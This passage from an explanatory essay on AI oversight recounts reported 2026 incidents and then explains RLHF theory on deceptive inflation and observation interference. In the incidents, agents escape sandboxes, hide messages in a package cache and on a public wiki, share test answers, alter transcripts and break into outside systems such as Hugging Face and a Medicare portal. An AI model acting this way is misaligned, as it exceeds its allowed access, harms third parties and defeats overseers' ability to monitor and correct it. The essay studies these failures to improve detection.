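| An OpenAI model opens non-public Medicare files | Records that OpenAI reviewed | OpenAI, by 10 September | At most 12 weeks | Unclear |

### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can attack a program through a known weakness. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with each other. But they all installed software through the same package cache, and they had learned to leave messages in it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the first message dates from 12 May, during an earlier training run. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet.

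Around that date an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious traffic in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using the cache as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

A week later the agents overloaded the cache and it went down. On 5 July investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The investigators took the cache offline, repaired the weaknesses they knew about, and let the evaluations resume on 7 July. Within about a day the agents were back on the internet, and they soon had a new message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or what it meant.

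More logging wouldn't have helped on any of these occasions. In May, one team's observations didn't reach the people who could act on them. On 27 June, the responders understood the situation accurately but judged it harmless. On 5 July, the leaders treated the problem as a break-in to one service, so they fixed the service and restarted the agents that had broken into it.

The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face cut off the intruder's access on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's storage already held transcripts in which its agents openly discussed the attack, and one agent had written that it was "potentially outside intended scope".

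The agents' activity in OpenAI's own network finally alerted the company on 19 July, but it did not yet connect that activity with Hugging Face. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, and that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its own investigation. Each company held part of the evidence, and they made the connection within a day of sharing it.

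OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but nobody had read these transcripts because it had concentrated the monitors on employees' use of coding agents, not on research runs. OpenAI reports that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, which is plausible given how openly the agents wrote. But it improved its monitoring methods using what it learned from this investigation, and it reports no false-alarm rate, so we can't tell how many other alerts the team would have had to check.

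An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had also responded better than they did on 27 June. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Under that rule, staff should have paused the June run, because the responders had confirmed that the alert was real.

### What METR could reconstruct

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

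METR tested how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 messages at random and searching for the action that posted each one. It concluded that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. Most transcripts lack some of what the agent did, partly because the agents' virtual machines were sometimes reset, which removed the most recent entries. Agents also exchanged some information through other channels, which METR believes carried a small minority of the traffic.

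METR also found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently on a small scale. OpenAI reports, however, that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors see.

Other evidence was merely hard to recover. The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI told METR that reconstructing them all wasn't feasible with the time and computing power available. METR estimated the timestamps and checked its method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. An overseer with more time and computing power could presumably have recovered the rest.

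Even investigators who knew what they were looking for had trouble reading the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, so METR gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. This cost about $400,000 in computing credits, or around $300 per transcript, including repeated analyses. One of the reading agents missed a large part of the data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described a deceptive act by one of the attacking agents so mildly that METR judged its account substantially misleading. METR caught these errors but expects that it missed others.

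OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all of the transcripts date from 7 July or later. METR therefore didn't examine the training runs in May or how OpenAI handled the warnings, so the investigation relies on OpenAI's word for this important part of the account. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who objects that METR's access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion". METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its findings.

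### A message board in public view

A different group of OpenAI agents, which did have permission to browse the web, left its messages on DSEwiki, where anyone could read them. DSEwiki is a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that agents began posting there on 24 May and left about 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. They were passing each other answers to timed research tasks.

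According to the timeline in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), a volunteer moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and began deleting them as spam. The moderator could see all the posts but not what was producing them. Some accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose such a name, and nearly all the edits came from Microsoft's cloud, which many companies rent.

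On 21 June somebody on OpenAI's network visited the wiki and browsed it as a person would. The posting stopped the next day, apart from a brief burst in early July. The researchers who later uncovered the episode infer that OpenAI staff had found the posts and shut the agents down. The timing makes this likely, though OpenAI did not disclose in its public statement when it learned of the posts. The public heard about them only on 4 September, 75 days after the visit.

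OpenAI said it had historically treated misaligned behaviour as a research question, to be reported in research publications. It handled the Hugging Face intrusion through its security procedures instead, and disclosed it the day after making the connection. Both episodes involved agents using an unauthorised message board to get around their tests. If OpenAI knew about the wiki in June, it stayed silent for so long because of how it classified the evidence. According to Willison, Reuters cited two people who said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI denied a related claim that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

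The Hugging Face attack prompted the researchers, who call themselves the Nightingale Collective, to search for other traces of agents online, and they found the wiki. The moderator had deleted many of its pages, but the researchers could rebuild them from the edit history.

Others soon reported more agent activity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes posts on a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki and a Vanderbilt University statistics page that had logged the agents' requests where anyone could see them. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites by 10 September, although nobody has independently confirmed much of it.

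For most of the new sites, the volunteers couldn't tell which company was running the agents. They also had to infer the agents' tasks from the posts. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes the German episode as probably a test of hacking ability, while SiliconANGLE describes web research tasks. The agents' transcripts would presumably show who ran them and what they were asked to do, but only their developer has those.

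### Real machines behind a "simulation"

OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to search its own transcripts. Anthropic had been testing its Claude models on hacking exercises built by a partner, Irregular. The instructions told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the machines online, and neither company knew.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. It initially reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. In one incident, a public software registry had automatically removed a harmful upload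 after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the upload only from its own search.

The transcripts contained evidence that the machines were online. Claude Mythos 5 was the model in one of the incidents, and Anthropic later showed fresh copies of it the results of its commands, one at a time and without the earlier conversation. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the run. An overseer who trusted the instructions would have had no reason to look for such signs, because according to the instructions the agent couldn't reach anything real.

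The first search was also incomplete, because the AI agents that Anthropic used to decide which runs could have had internet access overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic discovered the omission in August, while gathering material for an independent review by METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, in those transcripts.

It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests that had nothing to do with hacking. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

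That result is reassuring about the transcripts, but less so than one might think from the number 481 million. The only test of the search was whether it could find four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, and it found all four. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still do that about 6% of the time, so the test can't rule out, with 95% confidence, a catch rate as low as 47%. Even this assumes that the four incidents were no easier to find than unknown ones, and Anthropic designed the search after studying them.

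A reader can also miss an incident by believing false claims in the transcript. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated this as true. The same monitors caught the other incidents, and a separate set, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the Mythos 5 behaviour.

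Anthropic made a similar mistake. In July, it said the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. In its later assessment, it withdrew that explanation as too strong because it was based only on what the models wrote. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in a biased way to justify continuing. The transcripts record the attacks, but they aren't enough to establish what the models believed.

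### Twelve weeks in the Medicare case

On 18 June an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI told Services Australia, which administers Medicare, on 10 September, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) describes the government's anger at the delay. Part of the later delay may have been the government's, since *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) cites emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra.

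The twelve weeks include both the time OpenAI took to discover the access and the time it took to report it. If OpenAI discovered the access in early September, the main problem was that it failed to read records. If it knew in June, the problem was how it decided whom to tell. Better monitoring would fix only the first problem.

OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. This is strong evidence that it did not reach them if the logs list every file the model opened. If the logs show only that the model entered the portal, the review would have found nothing whether or not the model had opened patient files.

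### Missing from whose records?

Very little of the evidence in these incidents was missing from every record. The clearest exception is the activity missing from OpenAI's transcripts because machines were reset, some of which may never be recovered. Far more often, one overseer lacked a fact that another had. The wiki's moderator couldn't know who was running the agents, but their developer could look it up. Anthropic knew what its prompts said but not how the machines were connected, which a network check would have shown.

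An observation function is therefore specific to an overseer, and so is whether two states are distinguishable. A swarm of OpenAI's agents could have looked to the moderator like an ordinary spammer with the same habits, but OpenAI could easily tell the two apart. When one party already has the information an overseer lacks, requiring that party to report it can serve the same purpose as a new sensor.

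These incidents don't show that unobservable harms are rare, because we know about them from records that somebody eventually read. An incident whose records looked just like those of a safe run would not appear in the table. Break-ins are also unusually easy to find, because they leave traces on two sets of machines and often have a victim who may complain. Anthropic's search began with signs of internet access, so it would have missed harms that left none, like the lost backup in the cleanup example.

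## What happens when a system is trained on what the overseer sees?

Developers also use an overseer's verdicts to train AI systems, which makes a system more likely to repeat whatever the overseer approved. If the records the overseer sees omit something important, this training can't teach the system to take it into account, and may teach it to exploit the omission.

In the cleanup example, a human rater sees the same transcript whether or not the script deletes the backup, so both runs get the same rating. An agent that read the configuration file first would take an extra step with no benefit the rater can see. If raters even slightly prefer quick jobs, training on their ratings will teach the agent not to read the file.

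### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. A person picks the better of two attempts by the system, over many such pairs. A second model learns to predict these choices and turns its predictions into a score, and the system learns by trial and error to score highly. DeepMind (2017) reports that about 900 pieces of human feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

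OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a companion account of the same research, describes an early failure in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object while people judged its attempts on video. The robot instead learned to block the camera's view of the object with its hand, which looked like a successful grasp. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. This changed the observation function, which they could do only because somebody had noticed the problem.

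The usual mathematical account of RLHF assumes that such tricks are impossible because the rater sees everything. Let G(s) be the return of a course of events s, meaning its total value to the rater. The rater prefers s₁ to s₂ with probability

σ(β[G(s₁) − G(s₂)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

and β measures how reliably the rater picks the better option. If β is 1 and the rater chooses s₁ 73% of the time, for example, its return must be higher by 1. With enough comparisons, the choices therefore determine every return up to a constant, which makes no difference to which behaviour is best.

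### Apparent and true returns

Lang and colleagues keep this account but let the rater see only the records O(s), while the system sees the full state. The rater forms a belief B(s′ | o), which is the probability that s′ happened given records o, and judges each attempt by its expected return under that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all s′.

Training produces a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions. J(π) is the policy's average true return, G, and J_obs(π) is its average apparent return, G_obs. Ordinary RLHF treats the rater's choices as judgements of what really happened, so if each state always produces the same records, it learns G_obs instead of G and favours the policy with the highest J_obs. The same is true of direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate scoring model.

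Real people are less consistent than this, and their errors don't follow the formula exactly. The model favors RLHF because it assumes unlimited comparisons and a rater whose mistakes are perfectly informative.

### Why a policy that only looks best must mislead or overexplain

For any course of events, the rater may overestimate the return or underestimate it. Lang and colleagues define the two errors as

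E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) and E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

Let Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) be their averages under a policy π, and let π* be a policy with the highest true return. They then name two kinds of failure:

- π shows deceptive inflation if Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π*) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π*). The rater overestimates it by more, and it looks better.
- π shows overjustification if Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π*) and J(π) < J(π*). The rater underestimates it by less, but it is really worse.

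Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, illustrates deceptive inflation and overjustification in his interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child wants to go and play, but the parents have asked for a clean house. The child might sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. The child might also carry the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents notice the work, which is overjustification because it takes longer and interrupts their television.

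The main theorem assumes that the same state always gives the same records. Suppose the policy π looks best to the overseer but isn't, and the policy π* is best but doesn't look best to the overseer. Then π must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. At most one of the two errors is above zero for any s, so E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) is always equal to G_obs(s) − G(s). Averaging over everything a policy does gives

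Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

Compared with π*, the policy π has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so the right-hand side is larger for π than for π*. The left-hand side must be larger too, which means that

[Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π)] > 0.

At least one bracket must be positive. If the first is positive, π meets the definition of deceptive inflation, and if the second is positive, π meets the definition of overjustification.

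RLHF matters to this argument only because it explains why π has the highest apparent return. The rest of the argument holds for any process that selects what looks best, including a customer choosing between finished products. In the interview, Emmons says he suspects this is true but would want to double-check the mathematics.

The theorem doesn't quantify the loss, and it doesn't depend on what the system intends or understands. The robot hand could have found its trick by accident and repeated it because it scored well. "Deceptive" here describes the behavior's effect on the rater's beliefs and the selection that produced the behavior, which is a weaker claim than the word usually implies.

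### Hiding a failed installation

Lang and colleagues analyze this for the software-installing assistant whose rater sees only a log. The assistant first installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1. It may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. Success adds 10, and failure subtracts 5 because it can damage the system. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure this way subtracts a further r. A successful installation always appears in the log.

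If the log mentions the drivers and nothing else, the assistant either stopped there or hid a failure. Let p_H be the probability that the rater gives to a hidden failure. A failure that shows up in the log costs the assistant 5 in the rater's eyes. A hidden one costs p_H(5 + r) on average, since the rater thinks there is a chance of 1 − p_H that nothing went wrong. Hiding therefore pays whenever

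p_H < 5/(5 + r).

If r is 1, the threshold is 83%, so a rater who is 80% sure that a failure is missing from a silent log would still train the assistant to conceal failures. The threshold falls to 50% if r is 5 and to 10% if r is 45. If raters don't mind concealment in itself (r = 0), any doubt at all is enough for their ratings to reward hiding errors.

The following figures are for r = 1, a 50% chance that the installation succeeds, and a rater who thinks the two explanations of a silent log equally likely:

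| Policy | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF picks the last policy, which the rater overestimates by 1.5. In simulated training runs, the point at which the assistant switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly matched the formula's prediction.

More suspicion would fix this case, but it doesn't help when the installation is unlikely to succeed. If the chance of success is only 10%, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers, for a return of 1. But stopping leaves a silent log, and a rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values that log at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors shown looks better, at −2.5, so the assistant learns overjustification, making an attempt that will probably fail just to prove that it isn't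 hiding a failure.

With a less suspicious rater, hiding errors would again look like the best policy. No value of p_H produces the right behaviour if the chance of success is above zero but below one third, because an attempt with errors hidden always looks better than stopping. Stopping always leaves the ambiguous log, whereas the hidden attempt leaves it only when the attempt fails, and otherwise leaves a log that shows success.

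### Paying to be believed

In the second example, the assistant has installed the programming language Python and may now add NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful installation adds 5 to the reward, and a failed one subtracts 1. By default the log reports only errors, so a successful installation leaves the same log as not trying. The assistant can also turn on verbose logging, which confirms that the installation worked but lowers the reward by r, because the user doesn't want to read pages of output.

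Let p be the chance of success, and let p_D be the probability the rater gives to a successful installation when the log is silent. If the default installation is really the best policy, RLHF learns to skip NumPy when

p_D > ⅕[p(6 − r) − 1],

and to install it with verbose logging when p_D is lower. With p = 50% and r = 1, the threshold is 30%. A rater who is more trusting than that gives the assistant credit for work it never did. A less trusting one makes it prove its work at the user's expense.

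The assistant never chooses the default installation, whatever the level of trust. Skipping NumPy looks the same as installing it successfully, but only an attempt can produce a visible error, so skipping always looks safer. The simulations matched the formula in all but four settings, where the formula predicted that the assistant would skip the installation but it used verbose logging instead.

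Filan suggests in the interview that an overseer worried about misconduct might welcome overjustification, because the assistant is making an effort to keep people informed. Emmons agrees that it is less a new danger than a loss of performance in exchange for caution. The NumPy example supports this view, since with p = 50% and r = 1 the verbose installation is worth 1.5 on average, less than the default installation's 2 but more than the 0 from skipping NumPy. Verbose logs also have a drawback outside the model, because the monitors that Sun and colleagues tested found a smaller share of the evidence in longer sessions.

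The formal definition of overjustification is also broader than its name suggests. When a trusting rater teaches the assistant to skip NumPy, Lang and colleagues count this as both deceptive inflation and overjustification, although the assistant has justified nothing. A rater who isn't certain that silence means success slightly undervalues each silent success. Skipping the job avoids that error and is actually worse than the default installation, so it meets the definition. The theorem is still correct, but "overjustification" doesn't always mean that the system is being too informative.

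### Evaluators who run out of time

In these examples, the log lacks the evidence. In practice, raters also miss evidence that is in front of them. A system will probably learn to exploit these mistakes in the same way, because its training uses only the raters' verdicts.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real people. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Training barely improved correctness but raised the approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points.

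The evaluators also became worse at spotting errors. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65%, and for programs it rose by 18 percentage points. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented or selective quotations and wrote programs that were harder to read. Some programs passed every test the evaluators devised but failed the full set of tests.

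However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that, they argue, made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to game. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims. They reran only one setting, so the results in the others could still hold up, but Wen and colleagues' figures are now weak evidence about ordinary RLHF.

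In the programming experiment, the training score depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Wen and colleagues chose this score because their evaluators wrote only a few simple tests, and it agreed with human judgements almost as well as people agreed with each other. But a program can pass two known tests in ways that would not satisfy a person who chose new ones.

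None of this affects the theorem, which applies when training finds the policy that looks best. Experiments are needed to determine whether real training finds that policy and how often the best-looking policy is misleading.

### What if training took the rater's belief into account?

Ordinary RLHF goes wrong partly because it treats feedback as if the rater saw everything. A better method might interpret feedback according to what the rater believed. Given the information that people watching the robot hand believed it had grasped the object, such a method could treat their approval as approval of grasping rather than of blocking the camera.

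Lang and colleagues ask how much such a method could learn with unlimited comparisons and a perfectly accurate model of the rater. It could work out the return the rater expects given each possible log. It would then have to infer G from those expectations, and more than one G may fit them.

The answer uses two linear operations. B turns a return function into the rater's expected return for each set of records. Γ takes a reward for each momentary state and adds these up over a course of events. If G is the true return function, another one, G̃, fits all the feedback exactly when

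G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ is in ker B ∩ im Γ and c is a constant.

The kernel of B, ker B, contains every change to the returns that cancels out in the rater's expectations, whatever the records show. The image of Γ, im Γ, contains every return function that can come from adding up rewards for individual states. Their intersection, which Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity, therefore contains every change to what the rater values that would leave the rater's answers the same. If the ambiguity contains only zero, the feedback determines the returns up to a constant. Otherwise, more feedback of this kind cannot settle what the rater wants.

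The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely. Both are actually worth 10, but the rater would give the same answers if success were worth 110 with messages suppressed and −90 with messages shown, because the average would still be 10. A method that inferred the values 110 and −90 would teach the assistant to suppress messages every time.

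The NumPy example has none, even though its silent log is also ambiguous. Runs with clear logs are enough to work out the rewards for the states the assistant passes through when it stops after Python, and those rewards determine the value of stopping. The value of a silent success then follows from the rater's average for a silent log, as long as the rater considers both explanations possible.

Lang and colleagues tested the idea on four cases, with r = 1 throughout and a simulated rater whose belief the improved method knew exactly:

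| Task and chance of success | What the rater makes of a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that knows the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Installs, shows errors | Stops after the drivers (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% success | Skips NumPy | Default installation (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% success | Verbose installation | Default installation (best) |

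Knowing the rater's belief repaired three of the four cases. However, the ambiguity is present in both CUDA cases, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second to luck. Their theory guarantees only the two NumPy repairs. They also construct a case in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF would, so modelling the rater correctly can make behaviour worse if the method then picks one of those functions.

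### Can anyone know what the rater believes?

The calculation requires the probability the rater would assign to each possible course of events after seeing each possible log. Nobody could write this down for a real task, and people don't think in such detail. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed belief B cause at most proportionally small errors in the inferred returns. But the constant of proportionality can be large when two different sets of values would produce nearly the same feedback.

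*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes a more realistic model, in which people judge conduct by a limited set of features, such as whether the object was grasped or whether a proof is correct. A rater's belief is a list of how strongly each feature seems to be present, and the rater judges the conduct by adding up these strengths, weighted by how much each feature matters. The model also covers a rater who sees everything but can't tell whether the proof is correct.

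The ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs vary enough across observations. Suppose a rater is always exactly as confident that a program is secure as that it is correct. The ratings then show how much the rater values the two together, but not how much each one matters. They can separate the two only if the rater sometimes sees a program that looks correct but not secure, or the reverse.

Nobody has a list of the features people use, but Lang and Forré show that a substitute model can be enough. It must be able to represent every set of values and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows, and it must leave no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may already contain the concepts people use, but they report no experiments. A richer substitute is more likely to include the rater's real concepts, but it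 needs more varied observations to tell them apart.

A rater's belief can also change during training. Lang and colleagues show that if the rater knew the exact policy behind each attempt and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true returns would be equal on average, even if the rater saw nothing. But the policy changes as it learns from the ratings. Filan describes how the rater's expectation then defeats itself, because a rater who expects deception trains a system that overexplains itself, and one who expects honesty trains a system that deceives.

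Lang and colleagues give a case in which training never selects the best option, however raters choose their level of suspicion or otherwise change their ratings. Suppose an adequate option and an excellent one look identical, except that the excellent one occasionally goes wrong and produces a visibly poor result. If the rater scores their shared appearance higher than the poor result, training selects the adequate option, because it never risks the poor result. If the rater scores the poor result higher, training favours producing that result instead.

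### When the agent writes its own report

Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment and not directly on the agent's actions. This assumption excludes, for example, a system that manages someone's savings and falsely tells them that their savings are growing. Most agents write part of what their overseers read, as the false reports found by Smyth and colleagues show, so this looks like a serious gap.

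This does not affect the theorem's proof. The state can include whatever the agent has written, just as the CUDA example has separate states for a failure with and without its error message, so the records are still a function of the state.

Modelling the rater's belief is the harder problem. An agent deciding whether to hide an error message has two options, but an agent writing a report can choose among countless sentences. Training will favour the sentence that most raises the rater's estimate, and the rater is likely to have misjudged that sentence. A model of the rater's belief that is accurate for ordinary reports may therefore be wrong for the reports that training produces.

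Lang and colleagues suggest some ways to avoid modelling the belief, such as combining many ratings based on partial records with a few based on full records, which take more effort to produce, or letting the rater question the system about what it knows. When the outcome will eventually reveal the truth, it also helps to delay the rating until then, as in the shopping experiment of Liang and colleagues.

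### Why even a well-meaning assistant may hide things

These failures arise because training rewards the system for what the rater believes. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a system that shares the rater's goals can have reason to hide information.

In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows at the start what that reward is. Emmons and colleagues let each see only part of the world. An action by the assistant counts as observation interference if another action with the same effects and immediate reward would have given the human more information.

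Often the assistant does best by revealing bad news. Suppose it tries to install CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human doesn't run it. If the assistant turns logging on first, the human runs the experiment only after a successful installation, and the pair gain 0.5 on average. An accurate log is valuable here because the human uses it to decide whether to run the experiment, not just to grade the assistant.

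But the assistant may also know something it cannot say directly. In another example, the human asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the other software on the machine. The assistant's best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. The human sees fewer versions but picks one that works.

Shortening the list destroys information if each action is considered separately. But a human who knows the assistant's policy can tell from the shortened list which versions are compatible, and couldn't tell that from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies without interference, if interference is judged with the human able to take the assistant's whole policy into account. The assistant also doesn't need to shorten the list if it can tell the human which versions work, provided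 that sending messages has no downside and the human understands them.

A second reason to interfere is to learn what the human wants. Suppose a user is choosing between two computers without graphics processors. The assistant can test whether the user prefers machines with them by making one computer appear to have one and observing which the user picks. This helps it make many later choices on the user's behalf, but most people would call it a trick. The assistant doesn't need to do this once the user can state the preference directly.

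The third reason is that more information can lead people to make worse choices. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A user who reads the full manual learns which setting is better and by how much, while a user who reads a short summary learns only which is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose by the same formula as the raters in RLHF, which makes mistakes more likely when the difference looks small. With β = 1, a user who reads the manual gets 3.86 on average, and a user who reads the summary gets 3.93, because to that user the better setting always looks 4 points better. The gain is tiny and depends on that model of error. A person who knows for certain which setting is better has little reason to pick the other one just because the difference is small.

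Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which the assistant could hide some products from a shopper, and each of them knew only part of every product's value. Hiding a poor product conveyed what the assistant knew about it but kept the shopper from using their own knowledge of it. The more the assistant knew that the shopper didn't, the stronger its incentive to hide products.

An overseer therefore can't treat every omission as a sign of bad intent, or assume that an assistant with good intentions will leave complete records. The assistant could have shortened the list of CUDA versions to remove those that wouldn't work, or to remove those it didn't want the user to install. To tell which, the overseer would need to see the original list and know which versions are compatible.

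## Which added external records make misbehaviour detectable?

The assistant's original list of CUDA versions would be a new observation channel, and an overseer can usually think of many others to add. A new channel helps detect misbehaviour exactly when it distinguishes between a safe state and a harmful state that both produce the same records in all the existing channels.

### Drawing lines on a grid

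Mahran models an observer as a partition, which is a division of all possible states into cells. States in the same cell look identical to the observer, and states in different cells look different. Suppose the cleanup script's log shows only whether the script freed more than 40 GB. There are then four states to consider:

| | Freed 40 GB or less | Freed more than 40 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Backup intact | A | B |
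| Backup deleted | C | D |

The log distinguishes A from B and C from D in this grid, but it can't distinguish A from C or B from D, which are the pairs that matter for safety. A second copy of the log adds nothing because it contains the same information. A listing of the backup directory does distinguish those pairs, because it shows whether the backup is gone.

An overseer with several channels can tell two states apart if they look different on at least one channel. Mahran proves that adding an observer therefore lets a group tell more states apart exactly when the new observer can distinguish some pair of states that the group could not.

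A channel's level of detail is a poor guide to its value. In Mahran's example, a judge marks worked solutions by reading only the final answer, a digit from 0 to 9. The judge's partition has ten cells, one for each digit, and each cell contains one solution with valid reasoning and one with flawed reasoning. A second observer sees only whether the reasoning is valid, so its partition has just two cells, but the judge and the observer together can tell all twenty solutions apart. Ten more judges who read only the final answer would still have the same ten cells. Repeated samples from one AI judge have the same limitation. Averaging their votes may make the verdict steadier, but it doesn't help the judge tell more solutions apart.

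Safety requires a narrower condition than Mahran's. A thermometer in the server room would let the overseer tell apart many states that look the same in the log, but the overseer doesn't need to know the temperature to find out whether the backup exists.

### When a record is only a hint

In the grid, a state always produces the same records, but many useful records are only more likely in one state than in another. Two older results extend the idea to such records.

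In 1953 the statistician David Blackwell compared what statisticians call experiments. An experiment gives each state s its own distribution of records. Suppose that someone who holds a record e from one experiment could imitate a record f from another by adding random noise, without knowing the state:

P(f | s) = Σ K(f | e) · P(e | s), summed over all e,

where K describes the noise. The second experiment is then a "garbling" of the first. Blackwell's result, as Mahran summarises it, is that the first experiment is at least as informative for every decision problem exactly when the second is a garbling of it. Two copies of a log are a garbling of one copy, because anyone with the log can copy it. A model's summary of the log is also a garbling if the model saw nothing else. Such a summary may help a busy reviewer notice what the log contains, but it can't improve on the best possible use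 of the log itself.

In 1979 the economist Bengt Holmström studied how an employer should set pay when it can't see how hard an employee works. He showed that an employer that already bases pay on a record x gains from adding a record y exactly when y carries further information about the employee's conduct. This means that the distribution of y given x still depends on that conduct. The result is known as the informativeness principle.

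A record can meet this condition even if it reveals nothing by itself. Suppose somebody recorded the total size of the old logs on the server before the cleanup. That size doesn't depend on what the script later deleted. But if the old logs took up only 10 GB and the script freed 50 GB, the script must have deleted something other than old logs.

Adding an informative record may also leave a monitor's accuracy unchanged. In the earlier example, the 40 GB line appeared in 20% of safe runs and 50% of harmful ones, so the best possible balanced accuracy was 65%. Suppose the log also contains a warning in 40% of safe runs and 50% of harmful ones, independently of the line. The best possible accuracy is still 65%, because the line is the stronger evidence whenever the two disagree.

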